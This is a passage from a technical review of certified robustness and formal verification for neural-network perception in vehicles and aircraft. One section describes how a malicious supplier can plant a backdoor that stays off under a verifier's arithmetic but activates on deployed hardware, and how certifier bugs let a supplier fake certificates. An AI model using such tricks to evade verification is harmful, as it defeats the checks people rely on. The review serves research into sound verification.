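The crude methods attackers use usually take the input outside the certified ball. Cropping a video, covering a sign and composing a spam image from scratch all change far more than a typical certificate allows. Defenders can fairly answer that a certificate covers every change inside the ball, whether the attacker computed it from gradients, guessed it or made it by accident. The use of crude methods therefore counts against certificates only because the changes are usually too large.

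Defenders can also argue that engineers should close a hole before criminals find it, but whether this helps depends on the attacker's other options. If, for example, knocking over a sign costs €20 and subtly altering it costs €5,000, a certificate that rules out the alteration still leaves the €20 attack. The certificate would matter only if the cheap attacks stopped working or the attacker had a strong reason to stay unnoticed.

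The evidence about real attackers has two weaknesses. An invisible alteration might leave no trace to report, and Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it. Their case studies also come from phishing and spam, where attackers make money and can try again with little effort. Someone trying to make a car misread a sign has different motives and fewer chances. The evidence therefore justifies prioritizing low-effort attacks, but it can't show that nobody will ever attempt a subtle one against a vehicle.

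### The program that runs is not the function in the proof

A certificate can also be false without an attacker at the camera. Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness that people conflate. Theoretical soundness means that a verifier's bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. Practical soundness means that the bounds contain the output the deployed program gives, with all its rounding, on its hardware.

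A verifier's bound can be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for the deployed program, because floating-point rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is an example. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent 2⁵³, which is about 9 quadrillion, but not 2⁵³ + 1. A program that works from left to right rounds the first result back to 2⁵³, subtracts, and gets 0. A program that subtracts the large numbers first and then adds 1 gets 1. If the verifier uses the second order, it can conclude that the result is exactly 1, while a deployed program that uses the first order outputs 0. With 32-bit numbers, which neural networks commonly use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

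A malicious supplier can use such a sum to build a neuron that outputs 1 during verification and 0 on the customer's chip, keeping a hidden behaviour off until the network is in use. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors triggered by the order or precision of the arithmetic, and found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that covering every environment in which the network might run would take a verifier much more computation. A manufacturer could instead fix the order of operations on the deployed system, or use fixed-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions makes no difference unless a number grows too large to store.

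Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found more ordinary mistakes in the public code for the Lipschitz method of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, whose network abstains when it can't certify its answer. To estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, the code repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights, each time dividing the result by its length to bring it back to length 1. The code adds a billionth to the length first, to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights are very small, the true length can be less than that billionth, so the vector shrinks further each round and the estimate comes out too low.

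Tobler and colleagues exploited the bug using an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45% and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes cancel, so the network behaves as before, but the estimated Lipschitz constant falls sharply. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. They also found that the code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs.

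Even without the bugs, the estimation method can produce an invalid certificate. A valid certificate needs a value at least as large as the true constant, but the method approaches that constant from below and may stop before reaching it. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that approaches the constant from above and proved the code correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

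Their comparison of the two certifiers supports the defenders. On an MNIST network trained for robustness in the normal way, the old code certified 95.76% of test images at a radius of 0.3, and the verified certifier 95.74%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 36.17% and 35.95%. The flaws let a dishonest supplier fake a result, but they barely affected the results for honestly trained networks.

The verified certifier accepts only simple, fully connected networks, so developers who wanted verified code had to use a much less accurate network. The certifier's CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 57.7%, while the best unverified method of the time had a certified accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for the verified certifier also took 19 hours.

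The Dafny proof also assumes that the network itself runs in exact arithmetic, and Murray altered networks to exploit this assumption. In the MNIST network, Murray added a million to every neuron's value in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. The additions cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic such large numbers leave fewer digits for the small differences that decide the class, and the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The added constants don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier continued to issue the same certificates.

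A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance for rounding. An image passes only if

margin > L·ε + E,

where L limits how fast the margin can change in exact arithmetic, and E is an upper limit on the damage that rounding can do to the margin anywhere in the ball. Developers can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic before release and use the measurements to tighten E. The table gives the share of test images certified, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

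| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (handwritten characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The repair causes almost no loss in certification for small greyscale images but a large loss for CIFAR-10. Network size does not explain the difference, since the EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture. The image's length as a vector of pixel values, relative to the certified radius, matters more. That ratio is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST-ByClass. A frame from a car's camera has far more values than a CIFAR-10 image, so the loss could be worse at a similar radius. With 16-bit numbers, which many chips use to save time and power, the repaired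 certifier certified nothing.

An older verifier that accounts for rounding did worse. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray had set it to undercount the rounding. Murray's check is also fast, at 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Murray proved the theory behind it in the Rocq proof assistant, but the program that applies the theory is unverified Python, and the theory doesn't cover some of the special operations that chips use for speed.

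Further proofs could close these gaps, and they may be getting easier to produce. Tobler and colleagues estimated that formally verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. A year later, Murray developed the Rocq proofs with the AI systems Claude Code and ChatGPT, and audited the definitions and main theorems by hand.

Attack-based testing has an advantage here because it runs the deployed program, including its rounding and bugs, so every failure it finds is real. It would have exposed the doctored MNIST network, since attacks succeeded on thousands of the images the faulty code had certified. Anyone who receives a certified network from an outside supplier has good reason to test it with attacks as well as check the proof.

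### Does the word "guaranteed" mislead people?

Cullen and colleagues' broadest criticism is that the language of certification may turn it into security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them. Someone who reads "certified defence" may decide that other safeguards are unnecessary, although the certificate covers only one kind of change to the input, up to a set distance. They expect this problem to be worst among people without technical training.

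Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They agree, but fear that developers who believed they were fully protected would neglect other security measures, and that this would do more harm than the partial protection prevents. The second is that certificates are still a tool for specialists, who know the limits. Cullen and colleagues answer that specialists also need those limits stated clearly, and that the audience will widen if certification spreads.

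This account of how people behave is plausible, but the paper does not test it and reports no survey or experiment involving people who use certificates. Its closest evidence comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about any one person. Researchers in that field have studied how expectations of privacy affect what people do, and how explaining the mechanism can increase their confidence in it. These studies make the worry reasonable, but they don't measure whether an engineer who receives a certified network cuts back on monitoring.

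To test whether certification creates false confidence, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same network and the same test results, tell only one group that the network is certified, and compare the safeguards that each group keeps. Without such a measurement, nobody can say whether false confidence would outweigh the protection that certificates provide. False confidence has probably done little harm in vehicles so far, because so few builders have adopted certificates. Cullen and colleagues want researchers to prevent it by presenting each certificate as a limited assurance, tied to a particular attacker, distance and source of data.

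## The case for verifying only requirements that can be written down

Other engineers value formal proof but would use it on different networks. In their view, a proof is worth the effort when people can state exactly what a network must do and its input is a handful of numbers, but perception usually meets neither condition. Cofer (2023), of the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, takes this position for aviation in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Cofer recommends that the first highly critical networks on aircraft take a few well-defined sensor readings, each with a known minimum and maximum, rather than images. Cofer calls perception a strong point of neural networks but also the hardest case to verify, because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to state.

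### Ten properties and a collision

The usual example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a version of the table thinned out about 180-fold takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

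The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The last two determine which of the 45 networks runs, so each network receives only the other five. The system then chooses between no advice and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

*Reluplex* (2017) checked ten properties of these networks as its main test. One requires the network to command a turn whenever the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards its own. "Directly ahead" is a range of bearings and "towards" a range of headings, so the property covers a five-dimensional box of inputs, and the solver can check every point in it. Unlike local robustness, this property specifies the right answer, so a network that is consistently wrong fails the check.

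The property still concerns a single run of a single network, but whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move and what the networks output a second later. Closed-loop verification covers all of this together. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) applied it to the requirement people originally cared about, that the aircraft must never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

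They worked backwards from the collisions. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid and divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. If not, they dropped that path as impossible. Otherwise they went back another second, and repeated this until no paths were left or one reached a starting point outside the system's range of about 18 kilometres. Any path that reached such a point showed that the rounded system was unsafe, and they replayed it on the original networks.

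The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original networks failed too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's straight path when the networks turned it back. The search assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that never changed course. These assumptions make a failure more serious, since a real system must handle at least the ideal case, but they weaken any proof of safety.

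Bak and Tran obtained one such proof, for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Even the lower speed, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than airliners cruise. The proof also covers only the version that rounds its inputs, although a manufacturer could ship that version.

Random testing would have missed many of the failures. In encounters where the aircraft started with vertical separation, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 collisions, or about one per 21 million simulations. The ten properties had not ruled out the failures either. What researchers had proved differed from what people wanted, a difference called a specification gap. Researchers could find this gap because "never closer than 500 feet" is itself an exact requirement.

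### Boeing's networks and a table of exceptions

Cofer describes a similar analysis, using a solver called Marabou, of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned its own aircraft away, as intended. But it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* (2021) reports that another verifier, Venus, could also analyse two Boeing systems, identifying conditions for safe operation or producing counterexamples. An engineer can act on a counterexample of this kind because it is a specific situation in which the aircraft should have turned and did not.

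Christensen and colleagues go further and remove the network's mistakes. Their Safety Net runs the network at every point on a grid of situations, compares its advice with the original table, and stores the correct advice wherever the two differ. In flight, the system uses the stored correction if there is one and the network otherwise. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, so the list of corrections was short. The combined system agreed with the table at every grid point and, for horizontal manoeuvres, took up almost a thousand times less space than the table.

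This check guarantees nothing between the grid points, where real aircraft fly. An earlier version verified 304,000 whole regions, but only for aircraft at the same height flying at fixed speeds. The new study also uses a simplified system in which both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. "Correct" here means "the same as the table", so the Safety Net repeats any bad advice the table contains.

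These successes are in simple applications where, as Cofer points out, a network isn't strictly necessary, because alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Engineers can write down what the network should do because they already have another way of doing it. They use networks for cameras because they have no such alternative.

### Why a camera is different

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, while a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 brightness values. A verifier that could handle an input of that size would still need a requirement to check, and nobody has a formula for determining which arrays of pixels contain a pedestrian.

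*AutoSpec* (2024) identifies the need for hand-written requirements as a limit on neural network verification and tries to generate them automatically. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) shows one way to do this for networks that choose video quality or control internet congestion. It observes older algorithms that experts trust, groups situations in which they behave alike, and turns each group into a requirement for the network. These requirements exposed previously unknown faults. For pedestrian detection, however, the trusted reference is a person, who can label individual images but not every image in a region.

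*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network as the reference. A developer could then prove, for example, that a driving network brakes whenever a sign-recognition network reports a stop sign. The proof would be exact, but "stop sign" would mean whatever the second network reports, including its mistakes. Mangal and colleagues raised the same objection to using a network to judge whether two images have the same meaning.

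Engineers can instead write the requirement for the vehicle. "The aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line" is as exact as anything in ACAS Xu. To prove it, though, they have to make assumptions about the images the camera will produce.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees from it.

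The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its mistakes, including errors in heading. They did not try to analyse its 24 layers.

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, with a similar table for position, replace the camera and the network in a model of the moving aircraft. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft. A program called a probabilistic model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths that end in a violation.

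Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but pointing right. If the network reads this as pointing left, the controller will usually turn the aircraft further right. Combining the two tables with the controller's rules gives a probability of about 9.5% that the aircraft is misread and turned further right at the next step. This counts as a violation because the model has only three headings, so any further turn from "right" exceeds the limit. A model this coarse can be used to compare designs, but not to predict how often a real aircraft would exceed the limit.

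The researchers also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image when the network's internal values match a pattern associated with large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62.4% to 65.8% for position. In the example above, the probability of a wrong turn falls from 9.5% to about 4.7%. Model checking also gave lower probabilities of violations for the system as a whole, so better perception made the modelled aircraft safer.

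This result depends on Păsăreanu and colleagues' strong assumptions that the test images are independent samples of what the camera will see and that conditions never change. The modelled system takes another image after each rejection and gives up after ten in a row. If each attempt is independent, the probability of ten rejections is about 3 in 100 million. In fog, one rejection would probably be followed by another, so the system could give up far more often. The model also assigns zero probability to mistakes that never occurred in the test. The network never read "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but a true error rate of 0.14% would still produce no such mistakes about one time in twenty.

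Later work tries to relax these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table of errors for each environmental condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check that the guarantee still holds where the system will operate. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) updates the network and computes a new controller when the inputs change. All three still rely on measured errors, so they need data from the new conditions.

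### Does robustness improve the whole system?

Mangal and colleagues argue that robustness can make a whole system safer, citing the taxiing study and *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024; first appeared in 2022). They reason that more accurate perception led to stronger guarantees for the system, and that networks trained for robustness were more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust, so improving robustness should improve safety.

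The taxiing study supports only the part about accuracy, because its guard did not check robustness. The researchers could not use standard robustness checks, partly because TaxiNet outputs measurements instead of classes and partly because they had no access to its training data.

In one of the two cases that Calinescu and colleagues simulated, a mobile robot decides at each waypoint whether to continue or wait for another moving object to pass. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course. The method tests each prediction for local robustness and high confidence, measures the network's accuracy for each combination of results, and designs a controller that acts more cautiously after less reliable predictions. The robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of completing its journey without a collision.

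The robustness check does affect the system's behaviour here, but the robot's network takes five numbers describing the other object's relative position and motion, not an image. The controller treats a passed check as a sign that the prediction is probably right, and the evidence for that is a correlation measured on test data, not the proof. A check with no mathematical guarantee would work just as well if it predicted errors equally well.

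### Giving the controller a range it can trust

A certificate can do more if the controller is designed to use it. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that estimates road grip from camera images. Its steering controller accepts a range of possible grip values and keeps the car stable for every value in the range.

They first adapt randomized smoothing to account for which mistakes matter. Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 labels a road "wet" with a vote share of 0.6, "snowy" with 0.3 and "dry" with 0.1. An ordinary certificate rules out any change of label, which gives a radius of 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524), or about 0.19. But mistaking a wet road for a snowy one only makes the car more cautious, so the certificate could rule out only "dry". The radius then roughly doubles to 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.282), or about 0.38,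 without any change to the network.

For networks that estimate grip as a number, the method takes the median prediction over many noisy copies of the image. With the same noise, an attack of ℓ2 size 0.25 cannot move that median below the 31st percentile of the original predictions or above the 69th. The controller receives a range that covers this movement and the network's ordinary error. Covering larger attacks requires a wider range, which makes the car drive more cautiously or stop.

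The guarantee assumes that the network's estimate for the unaltered image is within a known distance of the true grip. Smoothing cannot establish that distance. If black ice looks like dry asphalt, the range may exclude the true grip even when nobody has attacked the camera.

For some objects, geometry can connect an image to what is actually in the scene. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) replaces the camera with a formula that calculates which pixels a flat object, such as a road sign, covers, given the object's exact shape and the camera's position and angle. The formula therefore defines which black-and-white images contain that particular sign, and there is no such definition for pedestrians.

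They used it to train a network that estimates the camera's position and angle from the image. They then tested the network on a grid of about 1.58 million camera positions and angles and added an allowance for those in between. For the position error, the bound is

η(L₁L₂ + 1) + e,

where η is the grid spacing, L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants for the image formula and the network, and e is the largest error on the grid. For a road sign, this gives 50 × (1 × 0.165 + 1) + 375.4, or about 434 millimetres. The bound on the angle was 21.8 degrees. For a set of runway markings the bounds were 2,033 millimetres and 31.5 degrees.

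These bounds limit how far the estimate can be from the true value, which is what a controller needs, but they are wide. The runway markings were a model 30 centimetres long, viewed from between 1.2 and 4 metres away, so an error of 2 metres could exceed the viewing distance. Standard geometric methods were usually more accurate on the sign, with median errors as low as 3.7 millimetres compared with 57 for the network, though they gave no usable answer for at least 14% of the views.

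The proof also sets L₁, the Lipschitz constant of the formula that produces the image, to 1. That formula has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the image is black and white and an arbitrarily small camera movement can flip a pixel. The term involving L₁ contributes only 8 of the 434 millimetres, so the practical effect may be small, but the guarantee needs a different argument at that step.

Even with that repaired, the guarantee holds only if the object is flat, has a known shape and is fully in view, and only a limited number of pixels are wrong. A large obstruction or a general change in lighting breaks these conditions. The method also certifies one image at a time. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest feeding the certified range into a tracker that combines successive images, but leave analyzing how errors develop over time to future work.

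### When a proof about the network supports a claim about the vehicle

A network-level proof supports a system-level claim when it guarantees something the proof about the rest of the system needs. A controller that tolerates position errors of 500 millimetres can use a certificate that bounds the error at 434 millimetres, provided the camera conditions the certificate assumes hold for the whole manoeuvre. A certificate that guarantees only a similar estimate for a similar image would not be enough, because both estimates might be two metres off.

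Stability can still be useful against an attacker if somebody has already measured how often the network is wrong. For example, an attacker might be able to alter each image within a norm ball while the taxiing aircraft is on the centre line, pointing right. If every image had a certificate, including those the network misreads, the attacker could not change the table of errors, and the probability of a wrong turn would remain 9.5%. If only the correctly read headings had certificates, the attacker might turn every other reading into "left" and raise that probability to as much as 48%. Certificates on wrong answers are therefore useful here, although certified accuracy does not count them. Păsăreanu and colleagues did not make this calculation, and it would still need test images that represent what the aircraft will see.

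Without an attacker, the certificates don't affect the calculation. The table comes from unaltered images, and certifying those images doesn't change how the network reads them. To reduce the 9.5%, engineers would have to make the network read headings more accurately, reject more of the images it misreads, or design a controller that tolerates the errors better.

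## How large the certified regions are and what they cost in accuracy

An attacker could not change the taxiing aircraft's table of errors if every camera image had a certificate covering everything the attacker might do. Image classifiers are far from that. On ImageNet, LipNeXt, the Lipschitz-bounded network of Hu and colleagues, has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and labels only 57.0% of unaltered photographs correctly. Ordinary classifiers passed 90% years ago, although they were trained on far more images.

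### Certified accuracy on standard test sets

Randomized smoothing was the first method that worked on ImageNet. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues used it to reach a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% at the same radius without training a new network. They passed each noisy copy of the image through a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and gave the cleaned copy to an ordinary classifier.

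The table gives results for the largest version of LipNeXt trained on each dataset. The two CIFAR networks also learned from artificially generated images.

| Test set | Classes | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
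| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 1,000 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 1,000 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet networks have the same design and size but were trained for different radii. Raising the target radius about sevenfold lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and nearly halved certified accuracy. Developers make this trade-off when they choose the radius to train for. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, an earlier network by Prach and Lampert has higher certified accuracy at 108/255 than a LipNeXt half its size (49.0% against 45.9%), but its clean accuracy is ten points lower, at 71.6%.

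LipNeXt's ImageNet results improve on those of other Lipschitz-bounded networks, but not on those of smoothing. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 is well below what smoothing achieved in 2022 at the harder radius of 0.5. However, LipNeXt is faster than smoothing, and its guarantee doesn't carry smoothing's small chance of error.

Networks that developers have only tested with attacks withstand larger changes. Brau and colleagues put the best empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 at 74%. The usual test lets an attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, which can move a CIFAR-10 image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, while the largest certified CIFAR-10 radius in the table is 108/255, or 0.42. The two tests don't match exactly, because an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. The 74% could also fall if somebody finds a better attack.

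### What the radii mean in pixels

Hu and colleagues don't state the image size or brightness scale they used for ImageNet. With the usual 224 by 224 pixels, three colours and a scale from 0 to 1, an image has 150,528 values. A change of ℓ2 size ε, spread evenly, alters each of them by

255·ε / √150,528 levels.

This is 0.66 of a level at ε = 1 and 0.09 at ε = 36/255. Image files usually store whole levels, so it may be easier to picture how many values can change by one level at once. That number is (255·ε)², or 1,296 for a radius of 36/255. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies two radii for street scenes, and the last row of the next table uses the smaller one.

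| Image size | ℓ2 radius | Levels per value, if all change equally | Values that can change by one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 36/255 | 0.65 | 1,296 of 3,072 |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 108/255 | 1.95 | all 3,072 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 36/255 | 0.09 | 1,296 of 150,528 |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 1 | 0.66 | 65,025 of 150,528 |
| 1024 × 1024 (street scenes) | 0.1 | 0.014 | 650 of 3,145,728 |

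Rounding alone can move an image outside the smaller certified balls. Storing brightness in whole levels shifts each value by up to half a level, which adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44 for a 224 by 224 image, three times the radius of 36/255. For the street scenes the distance is about 2, twenty times the radius certified for them. Rounding rarely changes a network's answer, because the errors point in a random direction, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

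The same ℓ2 radius also represents a smaller change in a larger image. Enlarging images from 32 to 224 pixels wide by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two of them by seven. A radius of 1 on ImageNet therefore corresponds to about 0.14 on CIFAR-10, very close to 36/255. At these matched radii, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4% on ImageNet and 81.7% on CIFAR-10, though ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes.

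Even a small certified ball gives some protection against a computed attack. In Brau and colleagues' example, a change of only 0.07 can push the ordinary network to a different label. A certificate at 0.14 rules out that attack, so the attacker has to look for a larger change.

### Why certification lowers accuracy

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a small change in an image can change a network's scores. Suppose two classes differ only in a faint texture, which changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. That texture can change the gap between the two class scores by 10 in an ordinary network, but by at most 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, in a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bounded network can still tell the classes apart, but it can't certify images of both beyond a radius of 0.05. Training for a much larger radius pushes the network away from using the texture and toward coarser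 features, which may be less reliable.

Sometimes small pixel differences are the only evidence of what an image shows. For example, a distant speed limit sign might read 50 or 80 depending on six pixels that differ by 30 levels in each colour. The two images are 0.5 apart in ℓ2 distance, so no method can certify both readings at a radius above 0.25. A car has to read small signs, so its developers would not want a network that ignores every change of ℓ2 size 1.

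The limit on slope also rules out many familiar building blocks. If one layer shrinks a useful difference, later layers with a constant of 1 can't enlarge it, so designers favour layers that preserve distances exactly. Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, slides a small grid of weights over the picture. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if exactly one weight is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. Filters that blur an image or pick out edges don't preserve all distances.

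LipNeXt therefore replaces ordinary convolutions with three operations. It mixes the features at each location with a matrix that preserves lengths, shifts some of the results by one position, and takes absolute values of some features. Without the shifts, a version trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% clean accuracy to 62.2%, because it could no longer combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Shifting every feature lowered accuracy to 79.0%, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this is because the network loses information about position.

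Smoothing avoids these restrictions but makes the classifier work on very noisy images. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 127 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64 that results from a vote share of 0.9. Reducing σ makes the image clearer, but at the same vote share the radius shrinks in proportion. A large image partly makes up for the noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. A good denoiser can use that repetition, but it cannot recover a small sign that the noise has wiped out.

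Some of the loss comes from loose bounds rather than from the network. Massena and colleagues attacked one of their Lipschitz-bounded networks and found that accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by more as the radius grew. They attribute this partly to their bound, which allows combinations of score changes that no image could produce. The attacks may also have missed some failures, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures.

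### The cost in computing time

Smoothing needs many samples to certify a large radius because it requires strong evidence that nearly all noisy copies would receive the same label. If all n sampled copies receive the same label and the allowed chance of error is 0.1%, the lower bound on that label's probability is 0.001 to the power 1/n. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that 100 copies can certify is about 0.75. It rises to 1.23 with 1,000 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.90 with 100,000, so each tenfold increase in computation adds less than the one before. Using 100,000 copies to certify every frame from a camera taking 30 frames a second would require 3 million network runs per second.

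Complete solvers face a different obstacle, because the number of cases they must check grows as networks get larger. The annual verification competition is the best public record of what they can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winning tool settled 2,575 problems in the regular track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. In 2026 the winner settled at least 87% of the 3,618 problems.

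This success rate doesn't apply to large image networks. Of the problems that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, 1,080 concern a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and 186 concern the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The rate also differs from certified accuracy, because finding a counterexample counts as a success for the tool even though it shows that the network failed. People who propose benchmarks also often remove images that are easy to certify or attack.

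The image problems give a better idea of the limits. For networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, on images 32 or 64 pixels wide, the time limit is 100 seconds per image. The competition also includes only 18 problems on VGG16, an older ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. The time limit for these averages 20 minutes, and in some of them only one pixel can change. The largest input, at 1.2 million values, belongs to a Collins Aerospace network with 1.8 million parameters. The organisers set six problems on this network and allowed an hour for each.

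Writing a good solver has become much easier. Wehbe and Bak used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to build the tool that came second in 2026, and it took them two months. Researchers can now try new methods and support new kinds of network with less effort, but the number of cases still grows.

Lipschitz-bounded networks shift most of the computation to training. Hu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter network takes about 18 minutes per pass through the ImageNet training set on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors.

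### Street scenes, object detectors and transformers

A car needs separate labels for the different parts of an image, which semantic segmentation provides by labelling every pixel as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. Massena and colleagues built a Lipschitz-bounded version of a standard segmentation network and certified how many pixels stay correctly labelled under any attack of a given size.

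They could have counted as lost every pixel whose own certified radius is below ε, but this would be too pessimistic. An attacker has one budget for the whole image, and the Lipschitz bound limits the combined movement of all the scores. Changing a set of pixel labels requires

r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ² ≤ ε²,

where each r is the certified radius of one pixel in the set. Suppose many pixels have a radius of 0.05 and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. Each changed label uses up 0.0025 of a total of 0.01, so the attacker can change at most four. To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels from least to most robust and adds them up until the budget runs out.

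On street scenes of 1024 by 1024 pixels, the Lipschitz method guaranteed a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at a radius of 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17. Prediction and certification together took about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Smoothing took about a minute per image, but with enough samples it guaranteed 83.1% at 0.1 and 84.8% at 0.17, where it used more samples. Even a few seconds' delay is unacceptable in traffic, so only the Lipschitz method could plausibly run in a moving car.

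These certificates come closer to a working perception system than any ImageNet result, but they cover only extremely small changes. They can also guarantee little about small objects. Roads and buildings fill most of a street scene, so an attacker could concentrate the whole allowed change on one pedestrian without much effect on overall pixel accuracy. In a separate test on images from bowel examinations, Massena and colleagues certified the share of polyp pixels that the network might miss. At a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss at most 61% of them, including those it missed without any attack.

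Object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, are further behind. The competition's shrunken version of YOLO passes a test if it still outputs at least one box for the same object, with enough confidence, after every allowed change. A detector could pass and still report a pedestrian who isn't there. The condition is a reasonable start for testing solvers, but a braking system would also need limits on false detections and on the position of the box.

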